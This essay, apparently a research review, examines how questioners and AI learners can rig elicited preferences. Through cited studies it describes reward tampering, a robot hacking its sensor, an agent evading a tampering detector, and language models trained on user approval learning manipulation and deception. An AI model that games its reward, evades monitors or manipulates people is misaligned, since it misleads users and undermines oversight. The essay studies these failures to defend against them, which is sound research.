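A learner that can predict people's answers has many milder ways to steer them. Armstrong mentions choosing whom to ask, asking when people are tired or alert, using ambiguous terms and picking convenient hypothetical cases. For example, people react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. If the learner will generalise from one case, it can ask about the one that leads to the result it is steering towards. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over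 the communication channel and feed itself the answers.

An AI that judges everything by its current values gains nothing from the seductive question, which is then worth 1.5, the same as silence. But it also won't ask an honest question when it has no idea what the answer will be, because it expects only 1 from asking. If the AI instead judges each possible future by the values it would have learned there, the honest question is worth 2 (the average of 1 and 3), so it asks. Judging this way gives the AI a reason to learn, but also a reason to influence which values it learns.

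### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that a safe learner might have. The reward function represents what the learner thinks people want, and the policy is how the learner chooses actions. A learning process is unriggable if, at every stage, the average reward function the learner expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise the process is riggable.

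Being uninfluenceable is a stricter requirement. Facts about the world must fix which reward function is right, or at least its probability, and the learner's actions can only reveal those facts. If μ is a possible world and h is everything the learner has done and observed, then

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. Actions can change the learner's estimate of which world it is in, P(μ | h), but have no effect on which reward function is right in each world, P(R | μ).

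In the paper's main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career the first parent they ask recommends. Banking offers a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The type of learning depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

| What the child expects | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
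| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, with even odds on which career | Even odds | Even odds | Uninfluenceable |

In the middle row, the child cannot change the odds by choosing which parent to ask. But if the parents happen to disagree, the career still depends on that choice, so no fact about the world determines it.

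This gap can matter a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss. Its goal is normally to make its own side win, but before the toss it can switch that goal to making the other side win. The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. Yet the program does better by switching, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

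Every unriggable process provably has the same average results as some uninfluenceable process, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. This offers less protection than it seems to, because two processes with the same averages also lead to the same behaviour. The equivalent process may also learn odd goals. In the child's case, if both parents would say "banker", it learns to value one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

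Worse, a riggable learner may choose an action that is certain to set back every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is right. The child in the first row will still ask her, because 9 points as a banker beat 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never makes this kind of sacrifice. Any riggable learner would do so under some relabelling of its possible goals.

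They also simulated the example with a robot that collects money or a stethoscope and loses 0.1 points per step. When the mother was certain to say banker and the father doctor, the robot walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going straight to the money. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the robot avoided them and took the money. It calculated an expected score of 4.9, because without an answer it still assigned banking a 50% probability. Its true score was −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

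Their remedy is to define the right goal by what would have happened without the learner's interference. Suppose an AI is told to follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope in an hour. It could write those instructions itself, but it would gain nothing by doing so if it were told to follow the instructions that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on. In a survey, the designers could fix a default questionnaire and define a person's preference as the answers that person would have given to it. Any other questions the learner asks would then only provide evidence about those answers.

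Relying on a default questionnaire stops the learner from choosing the frame but leaves in place whatever bias the questionnaire has. It also requires the designers to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable.

Armstrong instead proposes compensating the AI whenever its goal changes. This cancels any expected gain or loss from the change, so the AI has no reason to encourage or prevent it. But an AI that is indifferent to learning won't seek out useful questions, and it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

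### Why a correct model of framing removes the average gain

A learner that ran the journalist survey and took the answers at face value would conclude that 36 percent of Americans would admit communist reporters if it asked about them first, and 73 percent if it asked about them second. This learning process is riggable, because the learner can influence its conclusion by choosing the order of the questions. If a conclusion in favour of admitting them is easier to act on, the learner will ask about them second.

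A learner that accounts for the order effect would interpret the same answers differently. Suppose half of Americans favour admitting the reporters, and asking does not change this. When the question comes first, 62 percent of those in favour and 10 percent of those against say yes. When it comes second, 96 percent of those in favour and 50 percent of those against say yes. These invented numbers reproduce the survey's 36 and 73 percent. The learner starts with a 50 percent chance that a person is in favour, then revises it after their answer as follows.

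| Position of the question | Answer | How often people give it | Learner's belief that the person is in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 36% | 86% |
| First | No | 64% | 30% |
| Second | Yes | 73% | 66% |
| Second | No | 27% | 7% |

When the question comes second, a yes is weaker evidence and a no is stronger, because the order itself produces many of the yeses. The learner's average belief, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is 50 percent in both orders.

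This holds for any question, because of how probabilities add up. If h is the claim that the person is in favour, then

P(h | yes) · P(yes) + P(h | no) · P(no) = P(h)

The left side is the belief the learner expects to have after hearing the answer, and the right side is its current belief. If it expected to become more confident on average, it should already be more confident. Armstrong calls the same rule, applied to values, "conservation of expected ethics".

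The rule protects against steering only if the learner's model of framing is correct. If the learner asks the question second but interprets the answers as if the question had come first, its belief will average 71 percent. The learner cannot get the correct model from the survey, because the survey's two figures do not show how much each order shifts the answers.

A learner with a wrong model would not foresee this gain, so it would not plan to exploit it. But AI training works largely by trial and error. If versions of a system that ask the question second score better, training can reinforce that behavior without the system predicting the gain.

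A questioner can exploit a cutoff even when the learner's model is correct. Suppose a newspaper counts people as supporters when the learner is at least 60 percent sure that they are in favour. It would count 36 percent as supporters if the question came first and 73 percent if it came second, as if the learner had taken the answers at face value. To prevent this, the newspaper would have to report the average belief, or fix the order before anyone knows which result would be convenient.

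Armstrong identifies another loophole. Suppose the cake-or-death AI can make three of one and only one of the other, and will soon find out which is which. If it doesn't ask the programmers which goal is right, it expects to score 1.5 by making whichever is easier. If it expects them to name the harder goal, asking lowers its expected score to 1. Asking obeys the rule, since cake and death stay equally likely on average, but the AI expects to score higher by not asking. Armstrong therefore requires that asking leave the average probabilities unchanged given any other fact, such as that cake is easier to make. He doesn't know how to build an AI that meets this stricter requirement, and suspects that it may be too strong to be useful.

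### Questions that change the preference

All of this assumes that the question affects only the answer. If evenhandedness also changes what people want, then 36 percent are in favour after one question order and 73 percent after the other, and both surveys are accurate. A learner with a perfect model of framing would still predict different conclusions from the two orders, because its questions would change the preferences it is measuring.

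Making such a learner unriggable requires deciding which of a person's preferences counts: the one they had before the questions, the one they have afterwards, or the one they would have after hearing both sides. None of these is obviously right. Counting only earlier preferences would prevent anyone from learning from a good argument, while counting only later ones would reward the learner for changing people's preferences.

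*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when it can change what people want. All eight risk either permitting undesirable influence or being too cautious to be practical. Forbidding all change in preferences is not an option, because preferences also change from ordinary causes such as habit, maturing and other people's influence, according to research the paper reviews.

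### Separating the evidence from the learner's actions

Another approach is to stop the learner's actions from affecting the evidence used to judge them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies AI agents whose observed reward can differ from the true reward. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot learns about the shower's reward only while standing there, so nothing contradicts the reading.

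The general problem provably has no solution. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations, the opposite true reward with an opposite distortion would produce the same readings. In the worst case, any strategy's shortfall from the best possible result is therefore at least half that of the worst strategy. Treating the reward only as evidence of what people want doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent can still end up in a corrupt situation even when only a few are corrupt.

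The problem becomes solvable if the agent can get feedback about one situation while it is in another, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone whether it should stand in the shower. Suppose at most q situations distort the feedback. The agent can learn the true reward if it can get feedback about each situation either from a situation known not to distort it or from more than 2q different situations. With q = 2, five situations are enough, because the feedback from at least three of them, a majority, will be correct.

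This seems to support asking in many frames only if the hospital knows how many of them could have distorted Anna's answer. Three of her five answers favoured patient A, so the hospital could trust the majority if it knew that at most two frames had distorted her answer. But it cannot know this, and a single bias could affect most of the frames. The theorem is about faulty sensors, which distort feedback only in particular places, and Everitt and colleagues say that human irrationality and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions.

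When better feedback isn't available, one suggestion is to make the agent try less hard to get the highest observed reward. It instead picks at random among all the situations with high observed rewards, so it is unlikely to land on one of the few corrupt ones. If 0.1 percent of situations are corrupt and good ones are plentiful, its average shortfall is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A survey designer could similarly pick at random from a pool of acceptable wordings, though this helps only if most of the pool is sound.

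In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned decoupling into a training method. They describe a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to raise the score. It might do so by making the user easier to please, for example by encouraging them to give high ratings out of habit.

With decoupling, the assistant chooses two actions independently, carries out one, and asks the user to rate the other. The rating changes only how likely the assistant is to choose the rated action. Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 5 and flattery deserves 2, but flattery puts the user in a good mood that adds 10 points to whatever they rate next. In ordinary training, the user rates the action just taken, so honesty gets 5 and flattery gets 12. With decoupling, if the assistant flatters the user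 half the time, both actions get the extra 10 points in half of their ratings. Honesty then averages 10 and flattery 7, so training favours honesty.

Uesato and colleagues proved that this works whenever the distortion adds the same amount to every rating. They then tested it in a simulated 3D world, where an agent collected apples and its feedback depended on the distance between two blocks it could push. An agent with standard training tampered with the blocks in 78 percent of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. The best decoupled agent tampered in 6 percent and earned 13.7. An agent whose feedback did not depend on the blocks also disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes, so the decoupled agent's tampering was probably accidental.

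The decoupled agents also learned from approval of each single action and did not plan ahead for future ratings, and this simpler change produced much of the improvement. A comparison agent with this change but no decoupling tampered in 18 percent of episodes and earned 13.4. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

The researchers also trained a detector to penalise tampering. It had caught every case of tampering by another agent, but the agent trained against it found a new method that it often missed, moving the blocks a little at a time. This agent tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent the detector missed it.

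These results don't transfer easily to questioning people. The approval came from a pretrained network instead of a person, and the researchers assumed it was accurate. Their proof also fails if an action improves only its own rating. In the example, if flattery added 10 points only when the user rated flattery, flattery would average 7 and honesty 5, so training would favour flattery. A slanted question usually makes one answer more attractive instead of raising all ratings equally, so most framing effects break the proof's assumption. Users may also find it harder to judge an action the assistant has not taken.

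The danger extends beyond simulated apples. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk by Micah Carroll, reports that training language models to get a thumbs-up from users can produce extreme manipulation and deception.

### Asking, explaining and manipulating

A learner can rig its conclusion without manipulating anyone. The child who asks the mother because she will say "banker" does not change either parent's mind. But an interviewer with nothing to gain can accidentally change what someone wants. Formal tests of the learner are therefore not enough to determine when its influence on a person is acceptable.

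Franklin, Ashton and colleagues distinguish between preference change in general, permissible change and manipulation in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). They point out that people's surroundings, skills and own behaviour all shape what they want, so a change in preference doesn't by itself show manipulation. Whether the change is permissible depends partly on whether people want to have the new preference (a meta-preference) and partly on whether they accept how it came about. Someone may be glad to acquire a taste for opera by taking lessons, but object to acquiring it from advertising they never noticed.

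Several proposals try to separate acceptable influence from manipulation. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to unconscious influence because people can't understand why they have the resulting preference. They also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers influence manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) emphasizes permission and contrasts manipulation with self-development, in which people change their own preferences by gaining knowledge or experience.

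Whether manipulation has to be hidden is also disputed. Suppose the campaigner for press freedom tells respondents that asking about American reporters first makes people more favourable to communist ones, and then asks in that order. Some philosophers would say this cannot be manipulation, because the campaigner has disclosed it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* argues that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. That seems right for framing, since the order may affect even people who have been told about its effect.

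Permission is also an imperfect test. A good argument can change someone's mind even if they never agreed to hear it, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. The questioner can also frame the request for permission. If the hospital asks Anna whether she would like "help to think more clearly about waiting times", her yes is weak evidence that she accepts whatever follows.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that anyone can always separate explaining, or even asking, from manipulating. Any question draws attention to some of a person's concerns. If the hospital asks Anna five questions about waiting and one about survival, it may lead her to give waiting more weight relative to survival without saying anything false. False beliefs are easier to detect, because the hospital can test whether Anna correctly predicts the outcome of each choice. There is no similar test for whether she gives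 each concern the right weight. These researchers still think partial solutions are possible, such as using a rough model of what the person would approve of to rule out the worst questions. That model would have to include some human values, though not all of them.

Any such definition is also hard to apply from the outside. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems*, point out that when a system repeatedly learns from its users, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned about the users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. The system's predictions improve in all three cases.

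*On Preference Manipulation in Reward Learning Processes* suggests predicting how material from an AI would change a person's preferences, and asking people to judge that change without seeing the material. They could then reject a shift towards extremism, for example, without reading the extremist articles that would cause it. This would slow training considerably, and it depends on predicting the change accurately. The description of the change also needs careful wording, since "becoming more committed" and "becoming more extreme" may describe the same shift.

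## Many questions against one when someone wants a particular answer

To get a particular answer, a questioner has to slant only one question in a single-query protocol, but most of the questions in a many-frame protocol. But more questions also give the questioner more contact with the person, and each question can influence the answer to the next. Which protocol protects people better depends on what the questioner controls.

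Nobody appears to have published a trial that directly compares how well a questioner can steer people with many questions and with one. The closest is Johnston and colleagues' comparison of two sets of questions, but both sets were the same length and nobody tried to steer the answers. The evidence therefore consists of arithmetic and of experiments that each cover part of the problem.

### Careless wording

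One poll suggested that over half of Generation Z wanted a dictator. It asked people whether they agreed with a statement that first mentioned a "strong leader" and then said this leader would not bother with parliament or elections. Researchers at King's College London suspected that people agreed with the first part and paid less attention to the rest. They tested several versions on 2,032 people aged 13 to 27 and concluded that only 6 percent wanted a dictator. That figure may be too low, since some people who would do without elections may still reject the word "dictator". But the large gap between versions shows that the original result was unreliable, which researchers could not have learned by asking only the original question.

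YouGov found that leading statements also affected answers about the UK's obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights. But another polling firm found that including the word "illegally" made little or no difference to answers about migrants crossing the English Channel in small boats.

Asking in several frames helps here because careless errors often push answers in different directions. Suppose each wording shifts a person's rating by about 15 points on a 100-point scale, in a random direction. The average of seven independently written versions will typically be off by less than 6 points (15 divided by the square root of 7). But if all seven contain the same mistake, the average will be as wrong as a single answer.

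### A questioner who slants some of the questions

Suppose a person rates a proposal from 0 to 100 in seven frames. Five honest frames produce ratings of 40, 42, 45, 48 and 50, and two slanted ones produce 90 and 95. The mean is 58.6, higher than any honest rating. The median, or middle rating, is 48. If the protocol used only one question, the questioner could have asked the most slanted one and reported 95.

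The five honest ratings have a median of 45, so the two slanted questions raised the median by 3 points, to 48. Slanting them further would not help the questioner. If both had produced a rating of 100, the mean would rise to 60.7 but the median would still be 48.

If fewer than half of the frames are bad, they cannot move the median outside the range of the honest answers. For the median of seven ratings to be above every honest one, the top four would all have to come from bad frames, but at most three frames are bad. This protection is lost once most of the frames are bad. If the questioner also slants the last two honest frames, so that they produce 88 and 89 instead of 48 and 50, the median rises to 88.

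The bound is also weaker for people whose preferences are unsettled. If the honest ratings were 20, 30, 45, 70 and 80, the same two slanted questions would move the median from 45 to 70. The new median is still within the range of honest ratings, but the shift could easily change a decision.

Whether most of the frames are honest depends partly on who writes them. Suppose seven people write one frame each, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of slanting it. A single frame picked at random is slanted 10 percent of the time, but four or more of the seven are slanted only about 0.3 percent of the time. If one person writes all seven and slants either all or none, the risk stays at 10 percent, so the extra questions don't help. More questions can also increase the risk. If seven independent writers each have a 60 percent chance of slanting their frame, four or more frames are slanted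 71 percent of the time.

The gap between 50 and 90 in the seven ratings is at least an obvious warning, but the ratings alone don't show which group is slanted. Perhaps the five lower frames share a bias and the two higher ones don't.

### When early questions affect later ones

The bound also requires that a slanted question does not affect the answers to the honest ones. Suppose the question that produced 95 comes first and raises each of the five honest ratings by 20 points. The ratings are now 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 90 and 95, with a median of 68. The median is still within the range of the honest ratings, but that range has moved. One honest question asked on its own would have produced a rating between 40 and 50, so asking once is better in this case.

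The journalist survey shows that such carry-over can be large even when the earlier question is not slanted.

A wish to appear consistent can cause a different problem. A person who has just given a rating of 95 may not want to follow it with 45, and may give 85 or 90 for the remaining questions. The answers will then agree closely, and a consistency check will suggest a stable preference. A hospital that saw seven such answers would be more confident in the wrong conclusion than if it had asked only once. Ariely and colleagues' experiments with arbitrary numbers suggest this could happen without people noticing.

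Randomizing the order of the questions limits the damage. With two slanted frames in seven, a slanted one would come first for only 29 percent of people. The questioner can avoid carry-over by showing each person a single frame, chosen at random, and comparing groups. Using many frames still helps the questioner estimate what a population wants, but the questioner can no longer tell whether one person's answers conflict.

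### A questioner who writes all the questions

In the British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, a civil servant explains how to get opposite poll results on compulsory national service by asking leading questions first. Ipsos tried his questions on 2,158 people in a 2024 study also titled *Yes, Prime Minister*.

Half of the respondents first answered four questions that made national service sound attractive. For example, 81 percent said they were worried about teenage crime, and 59 percent thought young people would welcome some authority and leadership. The other half answered questions that made it sound dangerous. In this group, 63 percent were worried about war, and 79 percent saw a danger in giving young people guns and teaching them how to kill.

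After the favourable questions, 45 percent were in favour of bringing back national service and 38 percent were not. After the unfavourable ones, 48 percent opposed it and 34 percent did not. The final question also differed, since one group heard "in favour of" and the other heard "oppose", so people's habit of agreeing with the questioner may explain part of the gap.

Each group answered five questions, but asking several offered no protection because a questioner with a goal had in effect chosen them all. Running both versions would have exposed the conflict between their results. The average of the two, about 40 percent for and 43 percent against, is also more cautious than either result alone. A long slanted questionnaire gives outsiders more chances to notice the slant, provided they can see the questions. Ipsos points out that British Polling Council rules require pollsters to publish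 all relevant questions in the order they asked them.

A questioner can also influence people before asking anything. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) did this for a benign purpose. RLHF algorithms assume that people judge options in a certain way, and the study aimed to get people to answer that way without changing what they wanted.

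Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. A person can judge a route by the points it collects or by how close it comes to the best possible driving. These standards can conflict, because a route that picks up coins while heading away from the destination may score more in the short run than one that heads straight there.

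The researchers tried three kinds of influence:

- **Displayed information.** They showed one group each route's points and another group its departure from the best driving, without telling anyone to use these figures. With about 40 people in each group, choices moved clearly towards whichever standard the screen displayed.
- **Training.** They taught people to calculate one of the standards and practise using it. This also had a clear effect, with 10 people in each group.
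- **Question wording.** They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people in each group, the effects were small, and only the first new wording had a statistically significant one.

In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about both the points and where the vehicle ended up. The only significant effect was to shift people towards judging the quality of the driving, which the researchers had not intended. Someone who slants a question can therefore misjudge its effect.

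The groups were small, and each person made dozens of choices, which the statistical tests appear to treat as separate evidence. That makes the results look more certain than they are. The reworded questions also differ from the original in substance, so people who answered them differently weren't necessarily inconsistent.

Still, this pattern is a problem for a protocol that varies only the wording, because wording had the weakest effect of the three. Training and displayed information normally stay the same across frames, so they can push every answer in the same direction. Training can also carry over to new material. People who learned to count points in one game still leaned towards that standard in a different game, though training in the other standard did not carry over, perhaps because it was tiring to apply.

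### Changing people's views between questions

A questioner who talks to people between questions may change their opinions as well as their answers. The best evidence of how much a conversation can change opinions is Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

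AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, raised it by 8.3 points. Of the people who opposed the policy at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When limited to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, though it still moved people by nearly 10 points. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. Some of the change may reflect good reasons, but some probably counts as manipulation because false claims are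 not good reasons.

One question gives a persuader fewer opportunities than seven questions spread over several sessions. If each opportunity had a 10 percent chance of changing someone's mind, seven would have a 52 percent chance. These figures are only illustrative, since Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of single conversations, not the combined effect of several on the same issue.

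Earlier answers can also help a persuader choose which values to appeal to. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed US defence spending with a chatbot that always gave the same accurate facts but framed them in terms of either pacifist or fiscally conservative values. A single conversation shifted attitudes, but the framing backfired when its values clashed with the person's. A questioner who has already asked about someone's values can avoid that mismatch.

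Many-frame protocols have one advantage against persuasion: they can repeat a question much later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Answers to seven frames on the day of the conversation might all have agreed, but asking again months later, with no contact in between, would have shown that most of the change was temporary.

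This is little help if the decision can't wait. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI by about 21 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision some months later, but people had already given real money the first time.

Warning people about bias might make them harder to persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested messages telling people that an AI favoured the party they opposed, and concluded that this perception makes the AI less persuasive. But the same warning could lead people to dismiss good arguments from an honest questioner.

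### Respondents who misreport

Respondents may want a particular result too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it certain norms. Asking the question in more frames would do little to stop this, because someone who has decided that the hospital should favour patients with long waits can give that answer in every frame. Their answers will then look unusually consistent.

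How the questioner combines people's answers matters more than how many frames there are. Suppose five people would honestly rate a proposal at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, but the last one exaggerates and says 100. The mean rises from 50 to 56, but the median stays at 50. The median resists exaggeration just as well when each person answers only one question.

Other false answers come from people who want to finish quickly. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), people suspected of using AI to complete a survey about drones and privacy differed from other respondents on six of nine opinion questions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. The researchers couldn't tell whether a chatbot had chosen these answers or careless people had clicked at random.

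Random clicking will usually produce contradictions across frames, so a many-frame protocol has a good chance of catching it. A chatbot may answer every frame the same way and pass, so detecting one takes a different kind of check. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* ended its survey with an optional coding task that few people attempt but AI can do easily, and excluded anyone who finished it in under seven seconds.

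### Padding the list of options

A questioner can also change the options instead of the wording. Suppose people choose their favourite description of Paris from a list, and 45 percent pick one about romance, 40 percent one about art and 15 percent one about food. If the questioner adds a near-copy of the romance description and the people who chose romance split evenly between the two, each version gets 22.5 percent and art wins.

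Asking people to compare two descriptions at a time avoids this, because those who like romance best will still choose it over art. But padding can then distort the result in another way, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. The standard RLHF method ranks options in the same order as their average win rate, which is how often each one wins across comparisons with all the others.

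Suppose romance beats art 60 percent of the time, romance beats food 60 percent of the time, and art beats food 75 percent of the time. The average win rates are

romance: (60 + 60) / 2 = 60 percent
art: (40 + 75) / 2 = 57.5 percent

Now the questioner adds a near-copy of the food description:

romance: (60 + 60 + 60) / 3 = 60 percent
art: (40 + 75 + 75) / 3 = 63.3 percent

Art takes the lead although nobody's preferences have changed, because its large win over food now counts twice.

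Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to options that resemble others. An option's weight is the share of all possible options that are closer to it than to anything else in the dataset. In one illustration, three options have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the original and its copy share the rest. In the Paris example, if the two food descriptions share one weight, art falls back to 57.5 percent and romance wins again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-copies have little effect on their method, provided people value similar options similarly and the data contain enough comparisons between every pair.

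Procaccia and colleagues also tested both methods on descriptions of Paris written by an AI model. The same model played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the rewards under the weighted method. The researchers used no human annotators and draw no conclusions about how common near-copies are in practice.

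A questioner can pad the frames as well as the options. In the seven-frame example, the questioner could add four slight rewordings of the question that produced 95. If each also produces 95, six of the eleven frames are slanted and the median is 90. Making similar questions share their weight might prevent this, and *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) sets out general conditions for such weights. But all the frames are supposed to mean the same thing, so a measure of similar meaning would group the honest ones with the slanted ones. It may be better to group frames by what they vary, such as order or reference point, and give each group equal weight.

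Overall, asking in many frames has a clear advantage against only two of the six threats.

| Threat | Asking once | Asking in many frames | Better protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless wording | The answer has the full bias of one wording, with no warning | Different biases partly cancel out, and disagreement gives a warning | Many frames |
| A questioner slants some questions | One slanted question can decide the result | The median stays within the honest range if most frames are honest and don't affect each other | Many frames |
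| A questioner writes all the questions | The questioner can slant the result | The questioner can still slant the result, and the answers may agree | Neither |
| A questioner changes people's views between questions | The questioner has fewer opportunities | More contact helps the persuader, though a much later repeat can expose temporary changes | Usually asking once |
| A respondent misreports | Nothing reveals it | Contradictions expose random answers but not a consistent strategy | Many frames against carelessness, neither against strategy |
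| Someone pads the options | Near-copies split an option's support | Near-copies distort average win rates unless the analyst corrects for them | Neither |

### AI systems as interviewers

AI interviewers could make many-frame protocols much cheaper, but they also let one questioner control every question and follow-up. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared AI-led and human-led interviews by text chat. The answers were equally relevant and did not detectably differ in specificity, and the AI got more questions answered per minute. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), people spoke nearly twice as long to an AI interviewer as in an interview without adaptive questions, and they covered more themes in three of the four parts.

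A longer interview doesn't necessarily reveal what someone would choose. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) concludes that interviews bring out people's traits but not how they make decisions. Anna might talk for an hour about fairness without making it clear who she thinks should get the kidney. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a large majority of participants felt that the conversation captured their views much better than a standard survey, yet many would prefer the standard survey next time.

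These findings concern the quality of the answers and people's experience of the interview, so they don't show whether the interviewer steered anyone. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kaiyrbekov and colleagues in which people left fewer questions unanswered with AI phone interviewers than with web forms, but the AI interviewers carried a higher risk of distorting answers through leading questions.

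Follow-up questions are an obvious way to steer someone toward a particular answer. *SparkMe* (2026), which describes an AI interviewer, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the person's answer. If Anna says she chose patient A because of the long wait, "So fairness matters more to you than survival?" is a leading question, because she has mentioned neither.

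Current training methods may not detect such influence. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, start with a profile of a user, generate questions and answers from it, and remove the answers step by step. They then train a language model to ask questions that recover the missing information. Since the profile exists before the questions, this training can't show whether the questions would change a real person's preferences.

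Extra questions take up the respondent's time, even if AI lets the questioner ask them with almost no effort. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and Tirumala, 2025) reports signs from two pilot surveys with an AI interviewer that shorter questionnaires may help more people finish and leave them more satisfied. If a many-frame protocol drives away impatient people, the answers it collects may be consistent but come from an unrepresentative group.

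AI interviewers would also make the missing trial easier to run. Researchers could instruct one version to steer people towards a particular answer and another to stay neutral. They would randomly assign each participant to one of these versions, and to either one question or seven frames. Comparing the two versions would show how far steering moved the conclusion with one question and with seven frames. A neutral interviewer could question everyone again a few weeks later to find out whether the steering had changed only their answers or also what they wanted.

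## Checking the questions as well as the answers

If one questioner writes every frame, comparing the answers will not reveal a slant that all the frames share. Several proposals address this by having someone check the questions, or by asking people how to settle their conflicting answers and which influences to allow.

### Using meta-preferences to settle conflicts

Anna's answers about the two kidney patients conflict, but she may also have a view about which of her concerns deserves more weight. That view is a meta-preference, and Stuart Armstrong has sketched how an AI could use it. He explained his scheme, Research Agenda v0.9, on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019).

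The scheme starts from partial preferences, which people hold within a mental model of a small part of the world. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema would rather go with a friend than alone, considering only the trip. Armstrong looks for preferences in mental models because he and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal people's preferences. He accepts that this choice is an assumption.

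The AI would find partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions close to the person's ordinary experience. Armstrong rules out long scenarios because the description could change the person's mind. The AI also estimates how strongly the person holds each preference, which gives its weight. It then combines the preferences as follows:

1. It groups similar partial preferences and extends them to situations the person has not considered.
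2. It puts them on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights. Armstrong considers preferences about the kind of person one wants to be more fragile, so he combines these in a way that avoids losing too much of any one of them.
3. It uses meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to.
4. It lets meta-preferences about the method itself, such as wanting to give simple preferences extra weight, change how the synthesis works.

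Default rules ensure that the AI reaches a result even if the person has no strong meta-preferences, and strong ones can override the defaults.

Suppose Anna's concern for waiting time has a weight of 6 and her concern for years of life has a weight of 5, which favours patient A. She also says she wants to think more about patients' futures, so the AI raises the second weight by 30 percent, to 6.5, which puts patient B ahead. But if the hospital had asked whether she wants to be more loyal to people who have waited patiently, she might have agreed to that instead, and patient A's lead would have grown. When a decision is this close, whoever words the question about meta-preferences can determine the result.

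Other AI safety researchers have raised objections to the scheme. Someone may value conscious experience but have no idea how to tell whether an unfamiliar physical system is conscious, and current machine learning can't work that out for them. Many people also have bad or ill-informed meta-preferences. Armstrong would then give their ordinary preferences more weight, but someone else has to decide which meta-preferences are ill-informed. Because his scheme constructs a person's preferences rather than discovering them, the AI also has no true preference to check its work against.

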